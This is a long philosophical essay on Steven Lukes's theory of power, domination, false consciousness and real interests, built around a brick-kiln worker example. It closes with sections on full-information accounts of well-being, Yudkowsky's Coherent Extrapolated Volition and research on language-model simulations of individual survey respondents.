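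Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, agreed that the old definition was flawed but thought that Lukes's admission of this undermined the rest of his argument. He suggested that Lukes could rescue the argument by recognising that he was not using a concept of power at all. Lukes had already conceded something similar when he said that his 1974 definition was really of "the securing of compliance to domination". This concession casts doubt on the title of his book more than on its subject, since one can still ask why the kiln worker accepts the rule against training women. But the argument now depends heavily on what Lukes means by domination.

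### What domination takes away

Max Weber thought that domination existed wherever people obeyed someone's commands, and he was interested only in rule that its subjects accepted as legitimate. Lukes objects that a coach would then dominate a football team that wins because it obeys him. The political scientist Ian Shapiro excludes the coach by saying that domination arises only from the illegitimate exercise of power. Lukes sees a problem with this too, because if legitimacy depends on what people in a society believe, a ruler can make his rule legitimate by teaching his subjects to accept it. The kiln owner's rule would then not be domination, because the worker thinks it natural.

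Lukes suggests that A dominates B when A has power over B and thereby makes B less free to live as B's "nature and judgment dictate". He takes the phrase from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, whose *Political Treatise* describes several ways one man can have another in his power. He can tie the other up or disarm him, which gives him only the other's body. He gains the other's mind as well if he uses fear, or grants favours so great that the other would rather follow his benefactor's judgement than his own. The kiln worker's situation is closest to the case of favours, because nobody has threatened her and she may be grateful to the family that employs her.

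Whether the worker is less free depends on what freedom is. On what Lukes calls the minimal view, people are free if nobody interferes with their doing what they currently prefer, however they came to prefer it. Lukes thinks this view is defensible but incomplete, because it also matters whether people's preferences are their own and whether they control their choices. He calls this autonomy, in a broad sense that covers both thinking for oneself and being true to one's nature. He adds that an autonomous person may willingly follow tradition, so the worker's conventional opinions don't show that she lacks autonomy.

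### Judgement and nature

Spinoza thought that people live by their own judgement when they reason well, and that one person can control another by deceiving him. Lukes adds subtler failures of rationality, such as wishful thinking, ignorance of statistics and mistakes that depend on how someone has framed a question. Suppose a moneylender keeps a village in debt by quoting his interest as 2 per cent a week, knowing that few borrowers will work out that this is more than 100 per cent a year. Lukes leaves open how far standards of reasoning vary between cultures, but the arithmetic in this example is the same in all of them.

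A person who calculates correctly can still make bad decisions if she lacks what Aristotle called **practical wisdom**, the skill of applying general principles to particular circumstances. People develop this skill by making decisions, so someone who makes all their decisions for them can prevent it from developing. Lukes's example is Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald treats his wife Nora as a child. Even if he always chose well for her, he could still be dominating her, because she gets no practice in choosing. The 1974 definition does not easily cover this case, since it depends only on whether he acts against her interests.

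"Nature" is harder to interpret than "judgement". It may mean **human nature**, in which case domination deprives people of something any human being needs to flourish. Here Lukes relies on Sen and Nussbaum's idea of capabilities, which implies that keeping women in seclusion dominates them whether or not they mind.

A person's nature may also be her particular **identity**. Nussbaum cites a report that Indian widows had learned to see themselves only as daughters, mothers, wives and widows, always in relation to men. Lukes counts this as domination because it denies them any other way of thinking about who they are. He also recognises the opposite case, in which campaigners press someone to identify publicly with a group when he would rather not, as may happen when a gay man's friends insist that he come out. Lukes's theory is more convincing because it allows that a group's own champions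 may dominate its members, which few radical theories do.

These interpretations can conflict. Suppose a devout woman has studied the arguments for seclusion, finds them sound and regards seclusion as central to who she is. If "nature" means human nature, her family dominates her by keeping her indoors, but if it means identity, an official who makes her go out may dominate her instead. Lukes accepts that the interpretations are not all compatible, which is one reason he still calls domination an essentially contested concept.

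### The power to mislead

Lukes uses "false consciousness" to mean a power to mislead, so a researcher has to establish both that people are wrong and how they came to be misled. Misleading people doesn't require lying to them, since the owner may sincerely believe what he tells the women about their abilities.

Sometimes the process leaves visible traces. Lukes quotes the sociologist Barrington Moore, who objected to explaining beliefs by cultural inertia. Moore pointed out that each generation has to learn its values again, and that people have been "punched, bullied, sent to gaol" and bribed to make sure that they do. If someone attributes the kiln worker's beliefs to tradition, a researcher can ask what happened to girls who tried to mould bricks.

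Other influences are harder to trace. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that people learn their social position through their bodies, in how they stand, speak and walk, until it feels natural. He called the lasting dispositions they acquire in this way "habitus". He also thought that people often fail to recognise power. Among the Kabyle of Algeria, for example, a gift can place the recipient under an obligation while looking like simple generosity.

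Lukes admires these observations but doubts the theory. The claim that society "inscribes" itself in bodies may be only a suggestive metaphor. Bourdieu inferred that such habits have an "extraordinary inertia", and he criticised feminists for expecting too much from consciousness-raising. Lukes replies that decades of feminism have probably changed how young women use their bodies, for instance in sport.

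Herbert Marcuse warned in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that politicians and the mass media were promoting a single way of thinking that increasingly shut out all others. Lukes thinks that power controls people's thinking this completely only in dystopian fiction. Power affects particular areas of their thinking, and a person may consent to being ruled but resent how she is ruled. The kiln worker may think that men should have the skilled jobs and still hate the foreman. Lukes cites the black American writer W. E. B. Du Bois, who described a "double consciousness", the sense of looking at oneself through the eyes of a contemptuous world. A person who notices this must also have some other view of himself.

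A worker who is only partly deceived can use the opinions that the owner has not influenced to examine those that he has. But partial deception makes the researcher's job harder, because he must work out which opinions the owner has influenced.

A person can be misled without having false consciousness. In *How Are Ideologies False?*, Leiter reconstructs Marx's idea and argues that ideological beliefs are false in a specific way: holding them is not in the interests of the people who accept them. If the owner falsely tells the worker that his grandfather built the kiln, he misleads her without dominating her, but he does dominate her if he falsely tells her that the law forbids women to fire bricks. The obvious explanation is that only the second lie affects her interests.

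Lukes defended the idea again in a 2011 essay, *In Defense of "False Consciousness"*. Harcourt (2011), in *Radical Thought from Marx, Nietzsche, and Freud, through Foucault, to the Present*, objected that Lukes treats false consciousness and Foucault's regimes of truth as mutually exclusive. Harcourt sees a family resemblance between Foucault's idea and Marxist theories of ideology, especially those of the Frankfurt School, to which Marcuse belonged. Lukes has good reason to keep the two ideas apart, even though both concern how accepted beliefs support those in power. A regime of truth would leave no way to correct the owner's lie about the law.

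### Whether autonomy replaces real interests

Lukes denies that the new formula is a retreat, though it can look like one because it no longer mentions interests. He says that real interests and false consciousness, suitably refined, "remain crucial" to understanding the third dimension of power, and that anyone who speaks of this dimension must attribute to people interests that they do not recognise. He did, however, give up the hope of a single correct list of real interests. In reply to the philosopher Ted Benton, he let their content vary with what an investigator is trying to explain.

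The formula is an improvement for an investigator. The 1974 test required him to know what the worker would choose if the owner had no power over her. Under the new formula, if the owner has lied to her about the law, the investigator can look up the law and ask who told her otherwise. That would show that her judgement was damaged, even if she would have gone on carrying bricks anyway.

The formula also deals better with the mill owner who closes the only bar in town for his workers' good. In 1974 Lukes was inclined to say that such power annihilates itself once the workers come to agree with it. By the new standard, the owner has made them less free to act on their own judgement, whatever they think of it later. But a lifeguard who drags a protesting swimmer out of a current also limits the swimmer's freedom in this way, for a minute or two. Lukes says that the constraint must be "significant",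 which presumably excludes the lifeguard, but someone still has to decide which constraints are significant.

However, in the same chapter Lukes also describes domination as a constraint on people's interests. The two descriptions cover the same cases only if living by one's own nature and judgement is itself an interest. Suppose the owner's lie happens to keep the worker out of a job that would have burned her. If domination is a constraint on interests, he has dominated her only if she has an interest in judging for herself.

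If she says she doesn't care who decides things as long as her wages arrive, an observer who insists that she has an interest in autonomy is ascribing that interest to her from outside. So autonomy is one of the real interests rather than a replacement for them, and Lukes has made it the most important.

Lukes's 2005 view is easier to defend than most. A liberal who defers to the worker's own answer about her interests usually does so because he respects her judgement, which gives him a reason to object when someone corrupts it. He cannot easily say that her judgement matters when she is interviewed but did not matter while she was forming it. This argument will not persuade someone who cares only whether people get what they want, or who agrees with Sennett that there can be dignity in dependence.

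Critics can avoid ascribing interests from outside by defining power as an unwanted intrusion on people's "formative practices", the activities through which they form and discover their interests. On this account, only the worker can say what her interests are, and a critic may say only that someone has interfered with how she arrives at them. These practices are social, because nobody forms interests alone, and they involve the whole person as well as the intellect. If the women at the kiln meet after work to sing and complain about their husbands, and the owner forbids it, he has exercised power over them, whatever they would have concluded about their interests.

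This view is less presumptuous than Lukes's and often easier to apply. The problem is the word "unwanted". Suppose the worker's parents taught her that respectable women do not go to such meetings, so she is glad when the owner bans them. If the critic accepts that she is glad, there has been no intrusion. If he says she would have minded had she grown up differently, he needs a counterfactual about her wants, as Lukes did in 1974.

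### Who is doing the dominating

In *Three-Dimensional Power*, Dowding (2006) accepted that people can acquiesce in their own domination and proposed a way to explain it. He used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what someone will do by treating them as having certain beliefs and desires. These predictions can succeed even when the person would give different reasons, because people have no privileged access to why they act. For example, the kiln worker may say she has never asked for training because she likes carrying bricks, but if she practises with the moulds whenever the owner is away, fear of a refusal explains her behaviour better.

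This gives some support to outside observers, but only about her reasons for acting. They may understand those reasons perfectly and still be wrong about what is good for her. Dowding also distinguished people who dominate knowingly from those who do so unknowingly, and thought the difference morally important. An owner who knows that women can mould bricks and denies it is more to blame than one who has never seen a woman try.

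In a later exchange, Dowding attributed much acquiescence to luck. Some people regularly get what they want because of their position in society, without having to act. His reply to critics, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, connects powerlessness with collective action problems, in which everyone would gain if they acted together but each has a reason to leave it to the others. Perhaps every woman at the kiln would like training but none wants to be the first to ask, so the owner keeps his cheap carriers without having to do anything.

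Lukes replied in 2021 that when dominated people seem to acquiesce willingly, power is the more likely cause. He argued that power relations can persist through inaction, in unconsidered ways and across generations. At the kiln, if the women only lack a way to act together, they should ask for training soon after someone organises them, whereas an organiser should at first find little interest if the owner's power has shaped their wants.

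Lukes had distinguished power, for which some agent is responsible, from structural constraint, for which nobody is. Hayward objected that his concept of power therefore left out many unequal limits on people's freedom. If builders everywhere demand cheap bricks, an owner who trained his carriers might go out of business, and it becomes hard to say who is keeping the women in their position. Hayward thought that even if nobody is morally to blame for creating a relation of domination, the people whose actions helped to produce it still have a responsibility to try to understand and change it.

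Hayward and Lukes moved closer in a published dialogue, *Nobody to shoot?*, where they agree that political responsibility matters to the study of power as well as moral responsibility. The title recalls a scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is evicting him and learns that there may be nobody to shoot. They still disagree about how to analyse such cases, where people clearly face social constraints but no powerful actor seems responsible. Hayward's position has an advantage for the kiln worker, because she needs the rule to change more than she needs to find someone to blame.

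### Pettit and the 2021 edition

The philosopher Philip Pettit also defines domination without asking what people would want. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is therefore still dominated. An investigator at the kiln could ignore the worker's contentment and ask whether the owner can dismiss her without giving a reason, whether any court would hear her and whether anyone else would hire her.

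These questions have fairly clear answers, but Pettit did not avoid relying on interests altogether. He first called interference arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. This definition raises the problem of which interests count, and he later referred instead to interference that the people affected do not control.

Pettit's account also misses some of what concerned Lukes. Suppose the worker gains a secure contract and a strong union, so that the owner can no longer interfere with her at will. Because of what he told her for twenty years, she may still believe that skilled work is beyond her. By Pettit's standard, the owner no longer dominates her, although she still lives by a judgement that he distorted.

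In "Domination and Consent", one of two chapters he added to the third edition of *Power*, Lukes (2021) discusses Pettit's "eyeball test", a test of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He also argues that people may consent to domination and that their consent does not make it legitimate. The test shows why consent is hard to interpret. A worker who lowers her eyes when the owner passes fails it, but she may think of this as good manners.

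The other new chapter examines several recent accounts of compliance. The Czech dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who displays a communist slogan in his window because it is safer. Lukes treats this as compliance without consent, since the greengrocer knows what he is doing. Shoshana Zuboff describes technology companies that predict and steer what their users do. Lukes thinks that these users, by contrast, have consented to a bargain by clicking to accept the terms, but without recognising what it involves.

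The last case resembles Gary. Javier Auyero and Débora Swistun studied an Argentine shantytown beside a petrochemical complex, where residents could not be sure whether the pollution was making them ill or whom to believe about it. Lukes argues that such uncertainty makes it harder for people to identify the harm and organise against it. An analyst needs no elaborate theory to know that parents there want healthy children. But the parents lack the ability to judge whether to protest, move away or stay put, and the 2005 formula describes that loss better than a test of what they would choose does. The analyst would still have to show that someone's power had helped to keep them uncertain, because even doctors can find it difficult to tell what has made a particular child ill.

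## Benton's paradox: who can say what dominated people would want

Radical writers have usually held that oppressed people must free themselves. The rules of the International Workingmen's Association, which Karl Marx drafted in 1864, begin from the premise that the working classes must win their own emancipation. The South African activist Steve Biko wrote that black people did not need a "go-between" in their struggle. Roberts, in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, traces this principle through socialist, abolitionist and anticolonial writers, and connects it with the awkward question of why the oppressed, who generally outnumber their oppressors, haven't already freed themselves if they can. In 1832 the English radical William Benbow answered that the people did not understand their true interests.

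Benbow's answer explains why people stay where they are, but it makes it hard to see how they could ever leave. Ted Benton called this problem the paradox of emancipation in a 1981 article, *'Objective' Interests and the Sociology of Power*. Applied to the kind of domination that interested Lukes, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Dominated people become free only if they free themselves.
2. To free themselves, they must recognise that their present situation is against their real interests.
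3. The power that dominates them has shaped their beliefs and wants so that they do not recognise this.
4. They will therefore recognise it only once they are free of that power, but they cannot get free of it until they recognise it.
5. If somebody else decides what their real interests are and acts on that decision, they have not freed themselves.

If all of this is right, nobody can emancipate the kiln workers. Benton did not think a group could succeed where individuals fail. If the workers let a party or a committee define their interests, they only become subject to another body that can manipulate what they want.

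Lukes accepted both sides of the problem, although he was not writing a programme for revolution. In 1974 he made the dominated person the judge of her own real interests, and he relied on this to keep tyrants from claiming the role. He also held that her judgement is unreliable while the other party has power over her. So only the kiln worker is entitled to say whether the rule against training women harms her, but she is not yet in a position to say it, and until she is, somebody else has to guess.

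### Benton's objections to the 1974 test

Lukes had written that identifying B's real interests is up to B. Benton replied that an observer does it on B's behalf, since B is not now in the required conditions and may never be. However good the observer's intentions, this is "other-ascription of interests, and not self-ascription". An analyst who reports that the worker would want training if the owner had no power over her is giving his own opinion, though Lukes's wording makes it sound like hers.

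This complaint about the wording is fair, but it is less damaging to the practice, because people often have to judge what someone absent would want. A man looking after his neighbour's house may call a plumber without asking her. His guess is acceptable partly because she will come home and can tell him if he was wrong. The analyst's guess about the kiln worker cannot be checked this way if the conditions the analyst imagines never come about.

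Benton also asked how anyone would know when A had given up enough power for B's answer to count. Suppose the kiln owner goes away for a month, and an interviewer asks the worker about training. She says that skilled jobs are for men, but her answer could be discounted because she knows the owner will be back. Then she inherits enough to live on for a year and gives the same answer. It could still be discounted, because the owner's brother runs the village shop. An interviewer who is sure that she is dominated can always find some remaining power to explain her answer. Polsby's complaint that no evidence could refute a charge of false consciousness then applies to Lukes after all.

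The interviewer can limit this problem without knowing exactly how far the owner's hold over the worker must weaken before her answers can be trusted. If she shows more interest in training each time his hold weakens, that is evidence that the owner's power was suppressing her desire for it. If his hold keeps weakening and her answer stays the same, the interviewer should start to believe her. The interviewer should also decide before starting what evidence would change his mind.

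Even when A has no power left, a third party, C, may be shaping B's choice. People seldom escape an employer's power without help, and the union, church or charity that helps them has its own views about how they should live. This objection therefore threatens some of the best available evidence. Lukes conceded the point in 2005, when he accepted that the women's groups in Andhra Pradesh support his view only if no such third party was pressuring their members.

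It would be hard to show this for any single group. But suppose some kiln workers join a Catholic charity, others a communist union and others a government training scheme, and most of them come to reject the rule. The organisations' opinions would then be a poor explanation for the workers' rejection of it, because the three agree about little else.

Benton then asked why "conditions of relative autonomy" should be the ones that define someone's interests. An observer could equally ask what the worker would want if she were fully informed, or well rested, or had tried both jobs. Her grandmother may think that a woman sees her interests most clearly when she is humble and listens to her family. By choosing one set of conditions, the observer already decides much of what the worker's interests are.

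Lukes can partly reply that removing the owner's power is the right way to test whether it explains what the worker wants. A doctor who suspects that milk gives a child a rash likewise takes away the milk and leaves the rest of the diet alone. But this only identifies what caused the want, and people can benefit from wants that someone else's power gave them. If the owner had bullied his carriers into wanting to read, they might well have been better off for it. Lukes therefore also needs the premise that wants people form independently are a better guide to their interests. He may be right, but his test assumes this premise, so it cannot show that the premise is true.

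Finally, Benton doubted that the person making the imagined choice would still be the worker. To undo a lifetime of the owner's influence, the analyst has to imagine her with a different childhood and schooling, and perhaps a different family. A woman with that life might want to run the kiln, but we would learn little about the worker's interests from what she wanted.

Bradshaw, the first critic to publish a reply to Lukes's essay, made a related complaint in 1976. He thought the test led towards a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena", in which people choose without any society around them. Lukes had himself accused Rawls of imagining people without a history. Lukes can answer that he asked only for independence from A. But the natural way to deal with C is to remove C's influence as well, and then D's, and an analyst who keeps doing this ends up with people choosing outside any society,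 as Bradshaw said.

Knights and Willmott commented on Benton's article in *Power, values and relations* (1982) and set out their own account in *Power and identity in theory and practice* (1985). They argue that people help to reproduce power relations by trying to secure an identity. The more someone depends on order and routine for a sense of who she is, the more any disturbance threatens her. For example, a woman whom everyone has known for twenty years as the strongest carrier may not want to start again as the clumsiest apprentice.

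Her reluctance might well outlast the owner's power, even though his rule did much to make her a carrier. This makes it harder to believe that removing his power would reveal wants she had all along. She would still have to decide whether the new opportunity mattered more than her old reason for refusing it.

### Lukes's answer in 2005

Lukes quoted Benton's objections in 2005 and answered them together. He wrote that they become less serious if what counts as a real interest depends on the investigator's explanatory purpose, framework and methods, which the investigator has to justify. An investigator who explains in materialist terms why workers compromise with employers, as the political scientist Adam Przeworski did, will treat material interests as the real ones. Another may use "real interests" to mean the basic capabilities that existing arrangements rule out.

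If interests are based on what explains people's actions, relative autonomy no longer has a special status to justify. But explanation is an odd basis for interests that people do not recognise. Hunger helps explain why a woman looks for food, but an interest in training that has never crossed her mind does not explain anything she does in that way. At most, it makes her failure to ask for training look puzzling, and only to someone who already thinks training would be good for her.

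The answer also makes the term less useful for criticising the kiln. Suppose an economist who studies the brick trade treats income as the workers' real interest and finds that carriers earn as much as the men who mould bricks. A campaigner who judges interests by capabilities still thinks the rule harms the women. If each standard suits its user's inquiry, the owner can quote the economist, and the campaigner cannot say the economist has made a mistake.

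She can still argue that what women are able to do matters more than what they earn, since Lukes requires investigators to justify their purposes. But that moral argument has to persuade people by itself, because calling its conclusion the women's "real" interests adds nothing. Lukes has kept the term for social scientists by giving up much of its critical use. He can restore that use only by defending a particular value, as he does with autonomy elsewhere in the book.

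The answer also does not resolve the paradox, which is a problem for dominated people as well as for those who study them. An investigator's explanatory purpose cannot help the worker decide whether to join a strike for training.

Lukes's view that power never misleads people about everything is more useful here, although he did not offer it as a reply to Benton. The paradox is convincing only if power has damaged people's judgement so badly that they cannot use any part of it to correct the rest.

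### How people revise their wants together

Suppose a moulder falls ill, and his wife secretly finishes his week's bricks, which turn out as well as his. Nothing the women have learned about skilled work accounts for this. Some of them may decide that she is a freak and believe what they were taught more firmly than before. Others may start to wonder what else they have been wrong about, and they don't need a theorist to prompt them.

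A woman with private doubts can do little by herself, so the next steps usually involve other people. Carriers who meet to complain about late wages may discover that several of them know about the bricks. They ask the foreman to let one woman try moulding, and he refuses. If he says that women are too weak, they can compare the weight of a mould with the loads they carry every day. At each step they use some of their beliefs to correct other beliefs, without having to work out what they would want if nobody had power over them.

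This avoids several of Benton's objections. The women say for themselves what their interests are, and nobody has to imagine what they would want if they had been raised differently. They are the same people who used to accept the rule, and they can explain why they changed their minds.

The problem of third parties remains, because groups like this often need an organiser. Lenin discussed it in *What Is to Be Done?*, where he quoted the German socialist Karl Kautsky's claim that socialist awareness comes to workers from outside, through educated members of the middle class. James Scott thought Lenin treated workers as raw material for a revolution that others had designed. Roberts defends Lenin by pointing to a footnote where Lenin wrote that workers do help to develop socialist ideas when they gain the necessary knowledge, and that they should read everything written for intellectuals.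 Their difficulty was finding time for this while working fifty or sixty hours a week.

Lenin also thought that workers would not be independent if socialists left them alone, because employers and the tsar's supporters would keep trying to influence them. This is a good reason to doubt the paradox's premise about outside help. An organiser who tells the carriers what moulders earn at other kilns has not decided anything for them. He begins to take over if members cannot hear his opponents, vote him down, or leave without losing their friends. An outsider can check whether they can do these things. Lenin made open argument harder by claiming that any departure from socialist ideology strengthened bourgeois ideology.

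A radical who accepts this solution must also accept that a group may argue freely and still decide to keep the rule. He can still disagree with its members, but he can no longer cite their choice as proof that somebody has misled them. Until they have met and argued, he can only guess what they would decide.

### Reasons for getting by

Roberts thinks false consciousness is a poor explanation of servitude. He calls the standard account of it "worthless", both as a description of power and as an aid to people who want to free themselves. Dominated people often have good reasons to comply, and Roberts describes a conflict between people's "reasons for getting free and their reasons for getting by". A Russian worker who followed Lenin's advice, for example, risked his job, his home and his life for something uncertain and far away.

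Someone can see both sets of reasons clearly and still choose to get by. The paradox does not apply to her, because nobody has hidden her interests from her, but she still needs a way to act on them that will not ruin her.

The idea that people choose their own servitude is much older than Marxism. In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations put up with one tyrant, who was often "a single puny man". He blamed custom and trickery, but he thought tyranny depended chiefly on the men who help the tyrant control everyone else in return for a share of the plunder. Roberts concludes that a people only seems to enslave itself, because some of its members are helping to enslave others. At the kiln, the moulders may defend the rule because it protects their jobs, and their support could keep it in place even if every carrier resented it.

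Roberts is especially critical of the Frankfurt School, which he thinks came to treat domination as self-imposed through people's own moral beliefs. In Geuss's reconstruction, people's true interests are those they would form with perfect knowledge and freedom. Roberts objects that the struggle to end domination then becomes only an effort to enlighten people through argument. Lukes's 1974 test is open to some of this criticism, since it also relies on what people would want in better conditions. But Lukes held that other people's power shapes the beliefs of the dominated, so he did not treat their domination as self-imposed.

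Roberts prefers an approach drawn from Gramsci and the French Marxist Louis Althusser, who looked for ideology in institutions and everyday practices. On this view, institutions reward some kinds of conduct and punish others, and people's moral beliefs serve mainly to justify afterwards what they already do. The kiln worker would think skilled jobs are natural for men because she has lived under the rule for years. If so, training a few women might change her mind sooner than argument would.

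However, Roberts does not give up the distinction between what people want and what is in their interests. Anyone who organises dominated people has to make it, because organising them means asking them to put their freedom ahead of more immediate wants. Michael Rosen thought the theory of ideology encouraged activists to act on workers' behalf instead of representing them, but Roberts considers Rosen's view an overreaction. Still, he warns activists not to treat freedom as the purpose of life, because freedom is valuable for letting people live as they think best. He also criticises Lukács for writing as though there were one correct course of action, about which a true socialist could have "no choice and no hesitation".

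These warnings are sensible, and Roberts's argument should make researchers slower to attribute compliance to false consciousness. His argument reduces the number of people to whom the paradox applies, but it does not resolve the paradox for a worker who has weighed nothing up because it has never occurred to her that anyone could change the rule. Nussbaum's report suggests that such women exist.

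### How the five positions fare

The liberal view avoids the paradox most easily. It defines the worker's interests by what she says she wants, so nobody has to discover what she would want under other conditions. If she and the other carriers later decide that they want training, a liberal can support them then. But he cannot say that the rule is against her interests while she is content with it, which is the possibility radicals wanted to investigate.

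An **objectivist** can also answer part of Benton's question without asking what the worker would choose, since a doctor can examine her back. But this makes premise 1, that she must free herself, harder to defend, because if experts know what is good for her, they may see no reason to wait until she agrees. Objectivists who want her to free herself have to count control over her own life among the things that are good for her, as Nussbaum does, or work out with her what is wrong, as Khader recommends. Lukács's version is the hardest to reconcile with premise 1, because it lets a party claim to know the workers' interests better than any of them do.

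A relativist thinks Benton's question about why relative autonomy should be the favoured condition confirms that every choice of conditions expresses an outlook. The relativist has no paradox to solve, because he does not think there is an independent fact about the worker's interests. He must say that the principle that oppressed people should free themselves expresses an outlook too, so he can support the carriers' campaign only because he happens to share their values.

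Benton's paradox most weakens Lukes's 1974 view, which relies on the worker's judgment of her own interests but discounts that judgment while she is dominated. The view remains useful where people actually escape someone's power and say what they think, especially if they escape in different ways and reach similar conclusions. For people who never escape, its test yields only an observer's prediction of what they would want.

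Lukes's 2005 view handles the paradox better, because an outsider can repair some of the damage to a person's judgement without deciding what she ought to want. For example, a lawyer can correct the owner's lie about the law and let the worker decide what she wants. The view is harder to apply if her parents, priest and neighbours have all sincerely taught her that skilled work is not for women, because a lawyer can't correct that belief by showing her a document.

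## Whether AI can predict what people would want

Computer models of particular people might be better than a visiting sociologist at predicting what those people would want if they were free of another's power. Good enough predictions could perhaps supply the counterfactual that Lukes's 1974 test needs. Philosophers described what a perfect prediction would involve long before anyone could attempt one.

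### The advice of a fully informed self

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagined a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagined Lonnie-Plus, the same man with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, who makes no mistakes in reasoning about how to achieve his goals. Lonnie-Plus may not be thirsty himself, but if he were to step into Lonnie's place, he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful. On this account, what is good for a person is roughly what a fully informed version of him would want him to seek.

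Loeb (1995) notes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that the account is appealing partly because it ties a person's good to something in that person, so it is easy to see why he should care about it. The account also takes Connolly's test to its limit, because Lonnie-Plus knows everything relevant.

The kiln worker's fully informed self would know what moulders earn, how fast she would learn the work and who taught her that it was unsuitable for women. She would recognise any lie the owner had told, so nobody would need to imagine a world without him. The account helps less if he has shaped her tastes rather than her beliefs. Twenty years of taking orders may have left her with a real dislike of making decisions, which would remain even after she learned where it came from. Railton expects wants to change with beliefs, because people with similar beliefs tend to want similar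 things, but she might be an exception.

He adds that water is good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body and situation, which Lonnie-Plus knows, and not because Lonnie-Plus advises it. This suggests that anyone who wants to predict people's interests could study those facts directly, and could even test some predictions. For example, Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear fluids and drinks them, and he perks up while Lonnie stays listless.

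### Whether one advisor could know every life

Lonnie-Plus only has to choose a drink, but to say which of several lives would be best for someone, an advisor would need to know what each is like to live. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of his argument, distinguishes two ways the advisor might learn what each life is like.

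If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, she lives the second as somebody who has already lived the first. A woman who goes back to carrying bricks after being a master moulder doesn't find out what carrying is like for someone who has never held a mould. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she would experience each one fresh, but she would judge it at different times with different experiences behind her, and her judgements might conflict.

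Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Murphy compares this to the complaint that Rawls's imaginary contractors are too abstract. Lukes had already made a version of that complaint.

*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) raised two objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. One is that a person may not care what her advisor wants. For example, an advisor needs empathy to understand how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends. If the woman has no empathy, her advisor's wishes may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's menu means to someone who hates chocolate.

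The other objection is that the idea of the advisor may be incoherent. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, unlike choosing between flavours of ice cream, means choosing which sensibilities to develop. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

Norlin doubts that this proves such an advisor impossible. He points out that the objections apply only to *full* information, and that Rosati might accept an account based on all that a person can know. Shemmer (2011) draws a similar limit in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, arguing that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what it could reliably convey to me.

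These objections do more damage to a definition of a person's good than to a method of estimating it. An advisor who doesn't have to be perfect can leave some lives unranked. If the kiln worker wants to know whether she would prefer moulding to carrying, a cousin who has done both can tell her a good deal. But theorists of domination often ask about larger differences, such as whether a woman brought up to serve would have been better off if her parents had brought her up to lead. An advisor would have to appreciate the satisfactions of both deference and independence, and Rosati's worry seems strongest in such cases.

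### Yudkowsky's proposal

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a machine should work out what people would want. Yudkowsky was asking what goal to give an AI far more capable than its makers, and he didn't trust any programmer to write a list of moral rules for it. He wanted it to act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

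Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his **volition**, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes how a machine might work this out. It would build a model that predicts what Fred will choose and separate his values from his beliefs. It would then replace the false beliefs with true ones and run the model again.

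Separating values from beliefs is easy with the boxes but much harder with the kiln worker's view that skilled jobs are naturally for men, which mixes the two. Before correcting that view, someone would have to decide how much of it is a mistake.

Yudkowsky expected difficulties of this sort and named three of them. If the worker might come to want any of several things, depending on chance, her volition has *spread*. If she would resent having training and also resent not having it, her volition has *muddle*. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. She might agree at once that she wants the better-paid of two otherwise identical jobs, but need years of education before she saw the point of a women's union.

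Yudkowsky thought a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict badly and are too fond of interfering. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. He thought a machine might go further, but it should be more cautious about predictions that people would want something done than about predictions that they would regret it. It should also stop, rather than guess, when the predictions became too chaotic.

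The labour inspector could adopt these rules without a machine. A problem arises when the prediction goes beyond what people would now accept. Yudkowsky observed that Americans of 1800 would have found much of American life in 2000 horrifying, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He therefore doubted that people should have a veto over the future based on their present reactions. He may be right about 1800, but if people's horror at a prediction doesn't count against it, nothing they say can show that the machine has made a mistake. Polsby's objection to theories of false consciousness applies here too.

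### Simulations of particular people

Nobody has built Yudkowsky's machine, but researchers have built modest models of individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited more than 1,000 American adults through an online panel with demographic quotas. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for two hours. The participants also completed surveys and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers used the interviews and survey answers to make a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, imitate each person.

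They needed the repeat session because people do not always give the same answer twice. Suppose a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers after two weeks, and the model predicts 66 of the 100 correctly. Dividing 66 by 80 gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.83. A score of 1 would mean that the model predicted her answers as accurately as she repeated them.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the results of Park and colleagues on this scale. Models based on interviews scored 0.83 on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and adding survey answers raised this to 0.86. The score was 0.80 on a personality questionnaire and only 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices about money.

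These scores are high, but models given only demographic information scored 0.74 on the General Social Survey, so much of the accuracy comes from how demographic groups tend to answer. If most women at kilns say that skilled work is for men, a model can correctly predict that the kiln worker will say so without learning anything specific to her, let alone why she says it.

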